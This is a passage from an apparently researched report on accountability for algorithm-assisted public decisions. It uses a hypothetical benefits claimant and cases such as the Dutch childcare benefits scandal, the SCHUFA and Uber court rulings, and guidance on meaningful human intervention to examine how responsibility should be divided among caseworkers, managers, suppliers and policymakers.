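In the opinion article *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, Clyde (2021) argues that accountability should lie with the executives and technologists who run a system and design the review process, because reviewers are held responsible but have no power. He adds that an organisation with enough reviewers to justify every decision as their own would not need the software. That goes too far, since software can also help by finding the cases that most deserve a reviewer's time. But his point explains why budgets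 always put pressure on careful review. The EDPS likewise warns organisations against using a human to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. This arrangement instead protects the technology's reputation, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

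One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that human error was mainly to blame. It later emerged that managers had put off repairs to a pipe that had been clogging for weeks, and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

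Elish's discussion of aircraft explains how blame can fall on the operator without anyone intending it. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the autopilot does. Under the certification rules, an autopilot has worked correctly if it hands over control with the required notice. When a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. Marta's agency could similarly reason that the mistake must be the caseworker's, because the model flagged her claim as its specification required and the procedure gave a human the final say.

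The idea has limits. Elish writes about how the public and the press assign blame, mainly in the United States, not about legal liability. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press and the plaintiffs blamed the manufacturer. The technicians could not have seen the fault, and by the time the accidents became public, investigators had spent months tracing it to the software. Mistakes in benefits decisions also tend to emerge slowly, so a public scandal may spare the caseworkers. They are probably more exposed inside the agency, where a manager answering a single complaint can quickly find out who approved the decision.

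Elish is concerned with blame after a failure, while Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019) examines arrangements that put people in this position from the start. He calls a process "quasi-automation" when it is fully automated except for a human who rubber-stamps the result. His three cases are self-driving cars, border searches based on airline passenger records, and content moderation on social media. He considers it debatable how much the human really decides in each case.

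A fatal crash in Arizona in March 2018 shows how liability can fall on the human in the loop. An Uber test car struck a pedestrian while a safety driver sat at the wheel. According to Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, the software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but kept misclassifying her, and it warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before the collision. The car's original safety features might have stopped it in time, but they did not work while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment.

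She was partly to blame because she was looking down, allegedly at her phone. But a person at fault can also carry blame that belongs to others. Chiodo and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sarah Sterz and colleagues: the overseer must understand the system, have the self-control to act on their own judgement, have the power to intervene, and share the aims of the oversight. These conditions are also a reasonable test of when to blame a caseworker. A caseworker who knew that Marta's record was wrong, had time to correct it and confirmed the hold anyway bears some of the blame.

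### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays between a third and 96% of parents' childcare costs, depending on their income. It pays in advance and settles up later, so a family can end up owing money without having done anything wrong. From 2013, the tax administration's benefits office used a risk-classification model to choose which applications its staff should check.

The most detailed account of the model is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), a report by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Developers trained the model on past applications that had turned out to be correct or incorrect. It gave each new application a score between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the past ones on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the childcare provider. According to the benefits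 office, staff in principle checked every application that scored above 0.8, then the highest-scoring of the rest.

One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Not being one raised the score, but not enough to make it high without other indicators. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens confirmed from the model's scorecards that the office used this indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax administration said it had been in use since 2013. The office dropped the indicator because it no longer helped to predict errors. The authority found that using it had been unlawful and discriminatory.

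The caseworkers who checked these applications could not see which indicators had produced a score. The tax administration confirmed in writing that caseworkers did not know why the system had selected a case. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) says the same, but relies on the authority's report. Amnesty adds that caseworkers could label an applicant a fraudster however small the error was. They had considerable power over the family but could not judge whether the model had flagged the case for good reason.

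A high score could delay a payment and lead to a request for documents. The consequences after that depended mostly on law, policy and how officials enforced them. The tax authorities treated a missing signature, or a late payment of the parents' own contribution, as enough reason to reclaim all the money the family had received. If a parent labelled a fraudster had received more than €10,000 in a year, or had to repay more than €3,000, officials also recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking, which barred the parent from repaying in instalments. The tax authorities used the €3,000 limit only to process thousands of instalment requests faster. They also had to show that their fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its costs, which gave them a reason to press claims whether or not the accusations were right.

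Officials also chose targets without the model. A separate team investigated organised fraud, often by looking into childcare agencies and the parents who used them. The tax administration says the model did not select these cases, although the team sometimes looked up the parents' risk scores. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials chose to investigate all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Some officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest".

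If the benefits office had switched off the model in 2013 and picked applications to check at random, a parent who had forgotten a signature could still have lost everything, though people without Dutch citizenship would no longer have been more likely to be checked. If the office had kept the model but let parents correct small mistakes, most of those it wrongly flagged would have faced only a delay and some paperwork. The model caused part of the discrimination in who was checked, but the ruinous consequences came from rules and practices that people had chosen.

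Families had to repay sometimes tens of thousands of euros at once, and those with low incomes often owed the most because they had received the most. Some lost their homes, their health or their marriages. When parents asked what was wrong with their applications, the tax authorities consistently refused to say. By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims.

The tax administration did little better at explaining itself to the data protection authority. In July 2017 it wrote that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks, but the head of its benefits office withdrew that answer almost two years later. An employee had deleted his database searches by nationality, citing the GDPR, so the authority could not establish how often he had run them.

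Correction also came late. The National Ombudsman had criticised the office's harsh approach in 2017. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented and the government promised each wrongly accused parent at least €30,000.

The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but the prime minister, Mark Rutte, stayed on as caretaker and then led the next one. Prosecutors did not open a criminal investigation into the tax administration, according to a newspaper report that Amnesty International cites. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, held the finance minister legally responsible for the unlawful use of data and fined him €2.75 million as head of the tax administration, according to the Dutch IT news site Computable. The junior finance minister had already accepted the authority's conclusions (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021).

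The caseworkers were not an obvious moral crumple zone. Public blame went mostly to politicians, and the parents suffered the consequences of the errors. The fine only moved public money from one part of the state to another.

### Does more explanation mean less responsibility?

The Dutch caseworkers saw an application only after the model had finished with it. Chiodo and colleagues argue that bringing officials in earlier would make decisions easier to explain but responsibility harder to assign. They build their analysis on the oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. This is a machine that can pause, put a question to an outside source and carry on with the answer. In their version, the official is the source. A question counts as "real" only if the answer can change which results are still possible. They distinguish three arrangements:

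- Trivial monitoring: the machine asks no real questions, and the person can only let it finish or stop it.
- Endpoint action: the machine does its work, asks one real question at the end, and the person's answer is the result.
- Involved interaction: the machine asks several real questions, perhaps with no fixed limit, and uses the answers as it goes along.

A route planner that offers a driver one route to accept or reject is trivial monitoring. If it offers several routes, the driver's choice is an endpoint action. If the driver and the planner work out the stops and timing together, the interaction is involved.

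The role of Marta's caseworker is harder to classify because his two buttons fit two descriptions. If refusing the hold counts as deciding to pay her, he answers one real question, and his role is an endpoint action. If the hold is the only result the system can produce, refusing it only stops the process, and he is a trivial monitor.

In a more involved version of his job, the software might first prompt him to check whether Marta's wage record looks complete. He rings the bakery and corrects the date. The software recalculates the score, then prompts him to judge whether the remaining ups and downs are normal for her kind of work. Anyone who later reads the log can see the prompts and his replies. But if the decision is still wrong, they may struggle to tell whether the fault lay in one of his answers or in a calculation between them. If he answers only a single question at the end, his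 part is obvious, but everything before it is hidden. Chiodo and colleagues conclude that this trade-off between explaining a decision and attributing responsibility for it is unavoidable.

They argue for this trade-off in prose, from separate assumptions, and their mathematics does not prove it. The mathematics provides precise definitions and uses the established point that a machine can solve more problems if it can consult the same source repeatedly than if it can do so only once, at the end.

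The formal model used by Chiodo and colleagues treats the person as a fixed source of answers, though a caseworker may well answer differently on his fortieth claim than on his first. They do not assume that the answers are correct, and they discuss fatigue separately. They also assume that the machine's questions reveal something useful about its workings. They point out that, in theory, one choice from a list could replace twenty yes-or-no questions, but the list would have 1,048,576 entries. The formal type of an arrangement is therefore weak evidence of how much the official understands.

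The most doubtful assumption is that assigning responsibility means finding out which contribution had the most effect. Chiodo and colleagues say that this may remain unknown even with a full record. But if the agency can rerun the software with one answer changed, it can often find out whether that answer mattered. An arrangement that makes it easy to see who pressed the button may also still be unfair to that person. Chiodo and colleagues accept this, and warn courts against placing the entire liability on the human.

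Courts can also assign liability without proof of who caused the harm. Chiodo and colleagues give the example of British workers who developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could prove whose asbestos had caused the disease. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. Parliament went further in the Compensation Act 2006, which lets a victim claim the full amount from any one of the responsible employers. That employer can then seek contributions from the others.

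### Who should answer for what

A fair division of duties depends on what each person can know and change. In Marta's agency, it might look like this:

| Person | Knows | Can change | Should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | Why the agency scores claims and how many holds to expect | The threshold, the budget and whether to use a model at all | The decision to use the model, and the harm to honest claimants that the agency accepts |
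| Supplier | What data the model uses and how it performed in tests | The factors, their weights and what the caseworker's screen shows | Faults in the model, and honest information about its limits |
| Manager | Caseloads, targets and how often staff override the model | Time per claim, training and who may release a payment | Conditions in which staff can check a score |
| Caseworker | The file, and what the claimant or employer tells him | The result of one claim, within the rules | Careful use of the time and information he has, and reporting problems |
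| Reviewer | The objection, the new evidence and the original decision | The result of a disputed claim | A fresh decision with reasons, and reporting errors that recur |

None of these people can deal with late wage records alone, because the caseworker and the reviewer who see them cannot change the model, and the supplier, who could change it, does not see Marta's file. Reporting the problem is therefore part of the caseworker's and the reviewer's jobs, and it should also shift responsibility. If the caseworker warns his manager that late records keep producing high scores, and the manager does nothing, the manager should answer for the next wrongful hold. An agency that keeps information from its caseworkers, as the Dutch benefits office did, should answer for what they could not have known.

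Dividing responsibility among five people may leave nobody answerable for the whole decision. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who described this "problem of many hands" in computing in 1996. Marta could spend months going back and forth between the caseworker and the contractor.

But Marta does not need to know how the agency divides up its duties. The agency can answer to her for the entire decision, much as the holiday landlords expected a city to answer for its contractors. It can get an explanation from the supplier, correct her record and pay her late fee, which no single member of staff could do. Afterwards it can claim the money back from the supplier if the contract allows, or give its caseworkers more time. Similarly, the Compensation Act lets asbestos victims receive compensation without first working out each employer's share. Data protection law also places responsibility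 primarily on the organisation, so the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could hold the minister responsible without proving which official had added nationality to the model.

This works only if the people inside the agency still face consequences. An official who insults families because of their background should answer for it personally, whatever the agency pays. If the agency reimburses Marta's late fee from a general budget, the policymaker may never notice what the threshold of 70 costs claimants. The agency could charge compensation for wrongful holds to the department that set the threshold. The Dutch tax authorities had nearly the opposite incentive, because they had to justify their fraud detection by the money it brought in.

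## Why do disputes gather around intermediaries?

Marta can hold the agency answerable for the whole decision, but she still needs a person to complain to, usually the caseworker or the reviewer. Other people question them too. A manager may ask the caseworker why he released so many flagged payments last month, and a judge may ask whether he decided anything himself.

Researchers have studied parts of this pattern but don't seem to have tested it as a whole. The explanation below is this report's own analysis, with sources for some steps.

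### Why the caseworker gets the call

Marta can reach the caseworker, but the developer works for a contractor she has never heard of, and the policymaker does not take calls about individual claims. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) maps the people and organisations around a Dutch city's benefits tool, with help from staff of the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between residents and the city. One staff member said the contact between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

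Pressing the caseworker may also help Marta, because he can release her rent money and the developer cannot. He may have less freedom than she thinks, like the clerk who could only refuse the digital insurance card. But she cannot tell from outside, and a phone call is an easy way to find out.

Someone also has to turn the score into a reason. Marta needs a reason she can dispute, such as that her income is too irregular, and a score of 83 doesn't give her one. The holiday landlords in the Amsterdam study asked what they were suspected of doing and paid little attention to the model's weights. The official who signs the letter must defend the reason it gives, even if he doesn't know why the model counts irregular income as a risk.

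His duties also conflict. He owes the agency speed, consistency and care with public money, and he owes Marta a fair look at her case. When a file is doubtful, she has grounds to complain if he confirms the hold, and his manager may too if he releases it.

Organisations sometimes steer disputes towards intermediaries. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes over AI systems. In several, the organisation defended its system by pointing to a human. After a faulty facial recognition match led Detroit police to falsely accuse a heavily pregnant woman, the police chief blamed "poor investigative work". The American insurer UnitedHealth stressed that its tool only advised the people who made decisions. The paper accepts that such claims are sometimes valid, but connects them with the moral crumple zone.

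Procedural rules can also direct disputes to intermediaries. When Medicaid recipients in Arkansas sued over an algorithm that had cut their hours of home care, the state argued that they first had to exhaust the agency's own remedies. The Arkansas Supreme Court rejected the argument. If the court had accepted it, their objections to the algorithm would have gone to officials who decide one case at a time.

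Finally, Marta's rights under Article 22 of the GDPR depend on whether the caseworker really made the decision, so her lawyer has a reason to question him even if nobody thinks he did anything wrong.

### From an outdated record to a wrongful refusal

De Troya and colleagues mapped Avola, a rule engine that caseworkers use when they decide whether someone qualifies for welfare. It applies written benefit rules to an applicant's data and does not learn from past cases. The city, which the researchers do not name, lists Avola as high-risk in its public register of algorithms and stresses there that a caseworker always makes the decision.

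Eight people took part in the study: four municipal employees, two members of the ombudsman's staff and two people from civil society organisations. Six of them added to a map of the system. The researchers then applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering that treats an accident as a failure to keep a process under control, even if no single part breaks. They looked for actions and omissions that could let harm through. One of the paths they describe runs like this:

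1. An applicant's entry in a government database is out of date, perhaps because he forgot to report a change or because a server failed.
2. Avola applies the rules correctly to the wrong facts and recommends a refusal.
3. The caseworker trusts the recommendation because he thinks that Avola simply carries out the law. If he disagreed, he might also have to write a justification for quality-assurance staff.
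4. He refuses the benefit, and the applicant complains.
5. The municipality sends the complaint to the relevant department, which passes it to the caseworker responsible for the case.

The complaint goes back to the person who missed the error. He may correct it this time, but the city may still not learn that other records are out of date. Its impact assessment did not track error rates. Where the form asked for them, the answer was that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached". If staff deal with complaints one by one, nobody has a reason to ask the contractor for a change.

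The applicant could go to the ombudsman, who would find a mention of "legal tests" in the assessment but no account of what they involved. A lawyer who wanted to sue would have the same trouble finding evidence. The public register confirms that the city carried out impact assessments but doesn't give their results. One of the ombudsman's staff said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power".

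This path is hypothetical. De Troya and colleagues found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's fundamental rights, and they did not follow a real applicant through the process. They also leave out the formal objection that Dutch administrative law allows against a benefit refusal, which would give the applicant a better chance than a complaint. But the information about how complaints are routed and which error figures are missing comes from the city's own staff and documents. It makes it plausible that the city would learn of a database fault only through separate arguments with caseworkers.

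### Why managers object to departures from the system

A manager may have the opposite complaint, that caseworkers depart from the system's recommendations too often. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model of this conflict. A "strategic decision-maker", such as a minister or the head of an agency, chooses an algorithm to achieve goals for society as a whole. A "practical decision-maker", such as a caseworker, sees its recommendation for one person and makes the final decision. The caseworker may have information about the person that the algorithm lacks, and may use it well or act on prejudice.

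The strategic decision-maker wants the algorithm with the highest value of

F(A) = g(A) + w₁ρ₁(A) + … + wₗρₗ(A)

Here g(A) is how well algorithm A does its main task. Each ρ is a statistic about society, such as the change in unemployment among women, and each w is the weight the strategic decision-maker gives that statistic. The formula assesses the algorithm, but the public is affected by what caseworkers decide after seeing its recommendations. If caseworkers can change any decision, the strategic decision-maker has no control over the result.

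Even a strict limit on changes may not protect the goal. In an invented example, Marta's agency wants to hold payments to shift workers and office staff at the same rate. Its model holds 50 of the 500 claims from each group, and caseworkers may change no more than 2% of the 1,000 decisions. Office staff have regular payslips and employers who answer the telephone, so the 20 mistaken holds that caseworkers identify are all in that group. Correcting them leaves 50 shift workers' claims on hold but only 30 from office staff.

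| Group | Claims | Held by the model | Released by caseworkers | Finally held |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shift workers | 500 | 50 | 0 | 50 (10%) |
| Office staff | 500 | 50 | 20 | 30 (6%) |

Every release was correct, and the agency made fewer mistakes than the model would have made alone. But shift workers now face a hold far more often than office staff, a disparity the policymaker wanted to prevent. No caseworker could have noticed this, because each saw only a few of the files.

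Ignoring the caseworkers can also lead a policymaker to buy the wrong model, as Tschiatschek and colleagues prove. In a numerical version of their case, suppose model A gets 900 of 1,000 claims right, model B gets 880, and caseworkers may change up to 50 decisions. They cannot recognise any of model A's mistakes, which come from a hidden flaw in its design. Model B's mistakes come from late wage records, which they can check, so they correct 50 of them. A policymaker who tests the models without the caseworkers will choose model A, even though model B gets 930 claims right after the corrections and model A still gets 900.

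The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often. The experiments are weak evidence of its frequency because they used Boston-area house prices and simulated decision-makers. When the simulated decision-makers corrected some decisions to match the known answers, accuracy rose from 45% to 55% and one of two measures of unfairness rose from 6.65 to 7.99. The other measure hardly changed. The original accuracy was worse than a coin toss on a problem with two roughly equally common answers, and the rise in unfairness was not much larger than the statistical uncertainty.

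Tschiatschek and colleagues recommend that organisations set clear limits for officials and carefully review the reasons when an official frequently departs from the algorithm. They also want policymakers to tell officials the goals. The two recommendations belong together because a caseworker who has never heard of the equal-rates goal cannot reasonably be held responsible for missing it.

Their model takes the policymaker's goals as given, and those goals may be wrong or even unlawful. An official who had quietly refused to average incomes under Robodebt would have frustrated the scheme's aims and protected the people it pursued. In the model, a prejudiced official and a conscientious one can both be out of line with the policymaker, so the manager needs to talk to the official to find out which kind the official is.

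### When officials object to the tool

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Anna Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed child-welfare workers at the Allegheny County hotline. Workers complained that the tool predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years, while they had to judge whether the child was safe now. The tool also did not use the allegations they had just heard from the caller.

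The workers knew little about how the tool reached its scores, so they tried to work it out from the cases they saw. Some felt pressure from the organisation not to disagree with it too often. The dispute is about the tool's design, which a hotline worker cannot directly change. She can override the score in the case in front of her, but her supervisor may then think she is ignoring the tool when she means to criticise it.

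The manager's worry about fairness can also be misplaced. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, draws on four years of decisions at the same hotline and interviews with its workers. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose cases the county investigated. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. Workers said they looked at the family's whole situation and allowed for the tool's limitations.

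The comparison is with a policy that the county never adopted, and a smaller gap does not prove that each decision was right. But the smaller gap does mean that a manager who demanded closer agreement with the score could have made the outcome less equal. The caseworkers in the Midwest who inflated children's scores show that letting staff depart from a tool also carries a risk, because they worked around it without making a complaint that the state could answer.

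### Courts ask who decided

A court may have to examine the person in the loop before it can decide which law applies. The leading European case concerns SCHUFA, a private German company that supplies banks and other businesses with scores estimating how likely people are to repay a loan. A woman known in the case as OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to erase some entries she considered wrong.

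SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score was itself an automated decision. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes this as the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

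The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) identified three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way. The court read "decision" broadly, to include a calculated probability. All sides accepted that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. The effect was significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

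The judges also thought that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, because it would have made no decision, and the bank generally could not explain the score, because it lacked the information. The judges held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. According to the National Law Review, the CJEU left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception to Article 22's prohibition.

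In the Dutch cases, the person who was supposed to have made the decision worked for the company. Uber accused six drivers of fraud or other harmful activity and deactivated their accounts, according to WageIndicator's case summary *April 2023*. Drivers for Ola, a similar service, asked for their "fraud probability score" and for information about how Ola allocated journeys, among other things (another WageIndicator summary). The Amsterdam District Court ruled on both companies' cases in March 2021 and ordered Ola to explain the logic of one fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) call this the first time a Dutch court recognised a right to such an explanation.

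The Amsterdam Court of Appeal went further on 4 April 2023. It found automated decisions in several of the companies' processes, including the allocation of rides, driver ratings, fraud scores and deactivations (Biber 2024, *Between Humans and Machines*). Uber had pointed to its Risk Team in Kraków, but the judges noted that Uber's own privacy statement described the deactivation of users identified as fraudulent as an automated decision. Software looked for suspicious patterns, such as repeated cancellations, and drivers received general messages that named no specific conduct. The judges concluded that the human involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

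Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, adds that the court did not let Uber use trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain its decisions. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, reports that Uber had wrongly refused information to three drivers, but that a fourth driver's case was not sufficiently established. Another WageIndicator summary says that all the deactivations involved meaningful human intervention. This contradicts both Eurofound and Biber, who cites specific paragraphs of the judgment.

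### What carries over to public agencies

SCHUFA, Uber and Ola are private firms, but Article 22 covers public agencies too. Suppose caseworkers at Marta's agency confirm 98 of every 100 holds. Her lawyer could argue that the caseworkers draw so strongly on the score that producing it was the real decision. The agency would reply that its caseworkers remain free to release a payment and sometimes do. The CJEU set no threshold for the rate of agreement, and a high rate may just mean that the model is good. A court would need to know what the caseworkers read, how long they had and what they wrote to claimants. In the Uber case, vague messages counted against the company.

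This puts the caseworker in an awkward position. If he tells the court he weighed Marta's file carefully, he accepts a share of the blame for the mistake, but if he says he confirms almost everything, he helps show that his employer automated the decision.

The argument about a gap in protection applies best to an agency whose contractor supplies the model and keeps its weights secret, because that agency knows as little as OQ's bank did. An agency that built its own model has the information and could disclose it. The Uber ruling is a closer comparison for such an agency, since it concerned one organisation's software and its own staff.

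SCHUFA also affects agencies that automate decisions openly under a national law. The CJEU held that the "suitable measures" in such a law must include at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express a view and challenge the decision. Marta would therefore have a stronger claim to a human reviewer than the wording of Article 22 suggests.

Courts have also examined public systems on other grounds. Biber describes the 2020 case on SyRI, a Dutch system that produced reports on people who might be worth investigating for fraud. The District Court of The Hague found that a report significantly affected the person, but declined to decide whether Article 22 applied. It ruled against the system under the right to private life because the legislation revealed too little about how the system worked. In Italy, after software had sent thousands of teachers to the wrong posts, an administrative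 court in Lazio held in 2019 that automation may play only "a merely auxiliary and instrumental role" in public decisions. The Dutch ruling put the burden on the legislature to explain the system, but under the Italian one more depends on the official, because an agency must be able to show that somebody did more than pass on a result.

### Disputes that bypass the official

People who object to a system as a whole often take their complaint beyond the intermediary. The disputes that Pi and colleagues studied involved campaign groups, trade unions, professional bodies, regulators and the press, as well as the individuals affected. In 2020, British students forced the government to withdraw the algorithm that had set their A-level grades that year. A teacher or examiner could not have achieved this by reviewing one student's marks.

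In Idaho, Medicaid recipients went to court over the formula used to set their care budgets. The state claimed the formula was a trade secret, so the recipients argued instead that they had never had a fair chance to contest the cuts. In 2017 a court ordered a replacement, but fourteen years into the dispute the state had not fully put it in place.

These cases are a serious objection to the idea that disputes always gather around intermediaries. Lawyers and NGO workers are intermediaries too, but if every helper counts, the claim becomes true almost by definition. A narrower claim fits the evidence better, namely that disputes about one person's result tend to reach the officials who handle the case, while disputes about the system tend to move past them.

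Pi and colleagues cannot show how many disputes take each route, because they looked for well-documented, high-profile cases, which leaves out arguments that ended at a benefits counter. They also found that many disputes begin with one harmful decision and then widen to the system's design and the organisation's practices. A claimant may start with the caseworker and turn to a newspaper or a court only if that fails. Robodebt is an extreme example, since early letters did not tell people how to reach the staff who understood the debts.

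### What the algorithm adds

Front-line officials were arguing with the public and with their managers long before they were given algorithmic scores. Lipsky described both conflicts in 1980, and Tschiatschek and colleagues cite a line of research, unrelated to algorithms, on officials who depart from policy. The housing and land disputes near Boston and Chennai also involved no algorithm, yet they centred on housing staff, village officials and the helpers who dealt with them. If Marta's agency scrapped its model, claimants would still ring the caseworker because he is the one they can reach and he can pay them.

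The algorithm does change what the caseworker has to defend. A caseworker who stopped a payment on his own suspicion at least knew what had made him suspicious. With the model, he must explain a judgement that somebody else built into software, possibly years before. Marta may think he is hiding the reason when he does not know it.

The machine's recommendation also gives managers a standard for judging the official's decisions. They always had rules and targets, but they could not easily compare each decision with a recommendation for the same file. Now every disagreement is recorded, and the official may have to explain it. Claimants and courts can use the same record as evidence of whether the official decided anything, a question that hardly arose before a machine could make the decision.

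Finally, a model can repeat one mistake across the whole agency. A caseworker's unfair habit affects only the claimants whose files he handles, but a model that misreads late wage records affects every claimant whose employer reports late. These claimants still complain separately, so forty caseworkers may each hear from one claimant and conclude that the error was isolated.

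## How should a system be designed when one official holds several roles?

Suppose Marta's agency discovers that forty caseworkers have each dealt with one complaint about late wage records, and responds by rewriting the caseworker's job description. He must now check every score, consider each claimant's circumstances, take their calls, help them put their case and sign the decision. Each instruction has a good reason behind it, but he cannot follow them all, and better training would solve only part of the problem.

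### Where the roles conflict

An official who argues for one side of a case cannot review it neutrally. If the caseworker helps Marta write her objection and then rules on it, he is judging his own argument. Marta also has to be careful what she tells him. If she once worked a shift for cash and forgot to report it, she could ask the charity adviser whether that matters, but if she asks the caseworker, he may have to act on it. An official who invites her to confide in him and then uses what she says against her does more harm than one who never offered to help.

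Putting the caseworker's name on the decision creates another conflict. If he expects to take the blame, he has reason to defend the model's output, because he can point to the score to excuse a wrong hold but not a wrong release. Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people, and a handbook told advisers that the system recorded every change. According to the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), advisers rarely went against the algorithm because they feared punishment. One adviser recalled a trainer warning that the ministry would check any corrections and that staff would have to explain themselves.

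A contact person without authority can only apologise. The Robodebt official who told Mr J that his debt looked wrong could not stop the demand for payment that arrived two days later.

However, some roles belong together. Listening to Marta and judging her as an individual require the same file and the same conversation. If the agency gave these tasks to different people, the official who decided her claim would never have spoken to her.

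### What each role needs

The entries below are inferences from the cases and arguments in earlier sections, and nobody has tested them as a set. The last row covers monitoring how the model performs across many claims, a task the agency also has to assign to somebody.

| Role | Information | Authority | Time | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dignity safeguard | The whole file, and what the claimant says about it | To depart from the model's output | Enough to read the file and check a doubtful fact | From targets that reward speed or holds |
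| Point of human contact | The state of the claim, and what would change it | To correct a record, or pass the case to someone who can | Enough for a conversation | Little |
| Advocate | The evidence, the rules and the usual defences | To speak for the claimant and take the case further | Sometimes months | From the agency, in pay and in management |
| Accountability allocator | Who knew about a problem, and who could have fixed it | To order a correction, compensation or a change to the system | Enough to reconstruct what happened | From the people whose conduct is in question |
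| Overseer of the system | Results for many claims, with a sample of independently checked answers | To suspend the model or have it changed | Regular hours without a caseload | From the people who run the model or chose it |

The caseworker can be both the dignity safeguard and the first point of contact, as long as he speaks to Marta before deciding. He can also tell every claimant which document would settle the doubt, but someone outside the agency should do the rest of an advocate's work.

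The reviewer needs the same information and authority as the caseworker but must be a different person. Neither should decide who is held accountable for a mistake, since either may have contributed to it. A senior manager outside the benefits department is better suited to that task.

A town with three benefits officials cannot fill all these posts. It could exchange objections with a neighbouring town, so that each reviews the other's decisions. Several towns that use the same model could also share an overseer.

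### Two approaches to the double role

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, put its guidance out for consultation in March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) dates the final version to 23 July. The March draft is about what makes a person's involvement meaningful enough that a decision no longer counts as "based solely on automated processing" under Article 22 of the GDPR. It covers the person, the technology, the working process and the organisation's governance.

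Much of the draft concerns the working conditions of the "assessor", its word for the person who acts on the algorithm's output. Assessors should be able to consider facts that the algorithm lacks. They also need a general understanding of how it reaches its results, enough time, and real freedom to reject its output. The authority sets no minimum time, because the right amount depends on the decision. To keep assessors alert, it proposes that agencies mix randomly chosen claims with the flagged ones, have staff decide some cases without the algorithm, or plant errors to see whether staff notice them.

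The authority says that assessors should not be punished for a mistake, but that the organisation must be able to check the quality of their work. It acknowledges that this monitoring can discourage people from openly questioning an algorithm, and says that careful communication can help. An agency could go further by showing each caseworker their own results and showing managers only team results, unless there are signs of misconduct.

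Baum and Laux argue that a caseworker who is part of the process may lack the distance to oversee it well. They propose dividing oversight into layers, so that different people watch individual decisions, look for patterns across many decisions and check compliance with the rules. They also propose that the software show the caseworker where his judgement differs from an independent benchmark. They accept that the conflict between the two roles remains even with both measures.

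They also describe how a person can gradually lose independence. In their example, a clinician has worked with an early-warning system in intensive care for so long that her sense of danger has come to follow its models' outputs, even when she overrides it. In the same way, a caseworker who joined Marta's agency after the model arrived might find uneven wages suspicious mainly because he has seen the model flag them so often. Asking him to think for himself would not help much. The benchmark has to come from another source, such as decisions colleagues made on claims without seeing a score.

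The two sets of advice overlap in practice, because the cases that the Dutch authority wants staff to decide without the algorithm could provide Baum and Laux's benchmark. They differ over how much a good caseworker can achieve. If the caseworker had the time, knowledge and power to correct Marta's claim, and used them, his involvement would probably count as meaningful under the Dutch guidance. Baum and Laux think the agency would still need someone more independent to monitor the system. The Dutch authority comes close to this view when it warns organisations not to make assessors responsible for overseeing the whole process.

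Neither text gives an agency a definitive answer. The authority says its guidance is not a checklist, and its summary of the responses, *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), records that several respondents asked what legal status the guidance would have. Baum and Laux make a conceptual argument and do not test their remedies. Their case for a separate overseer is still persuasive, because someone reviewing single files cannot see the system's patterns.

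### The contestable AI framework

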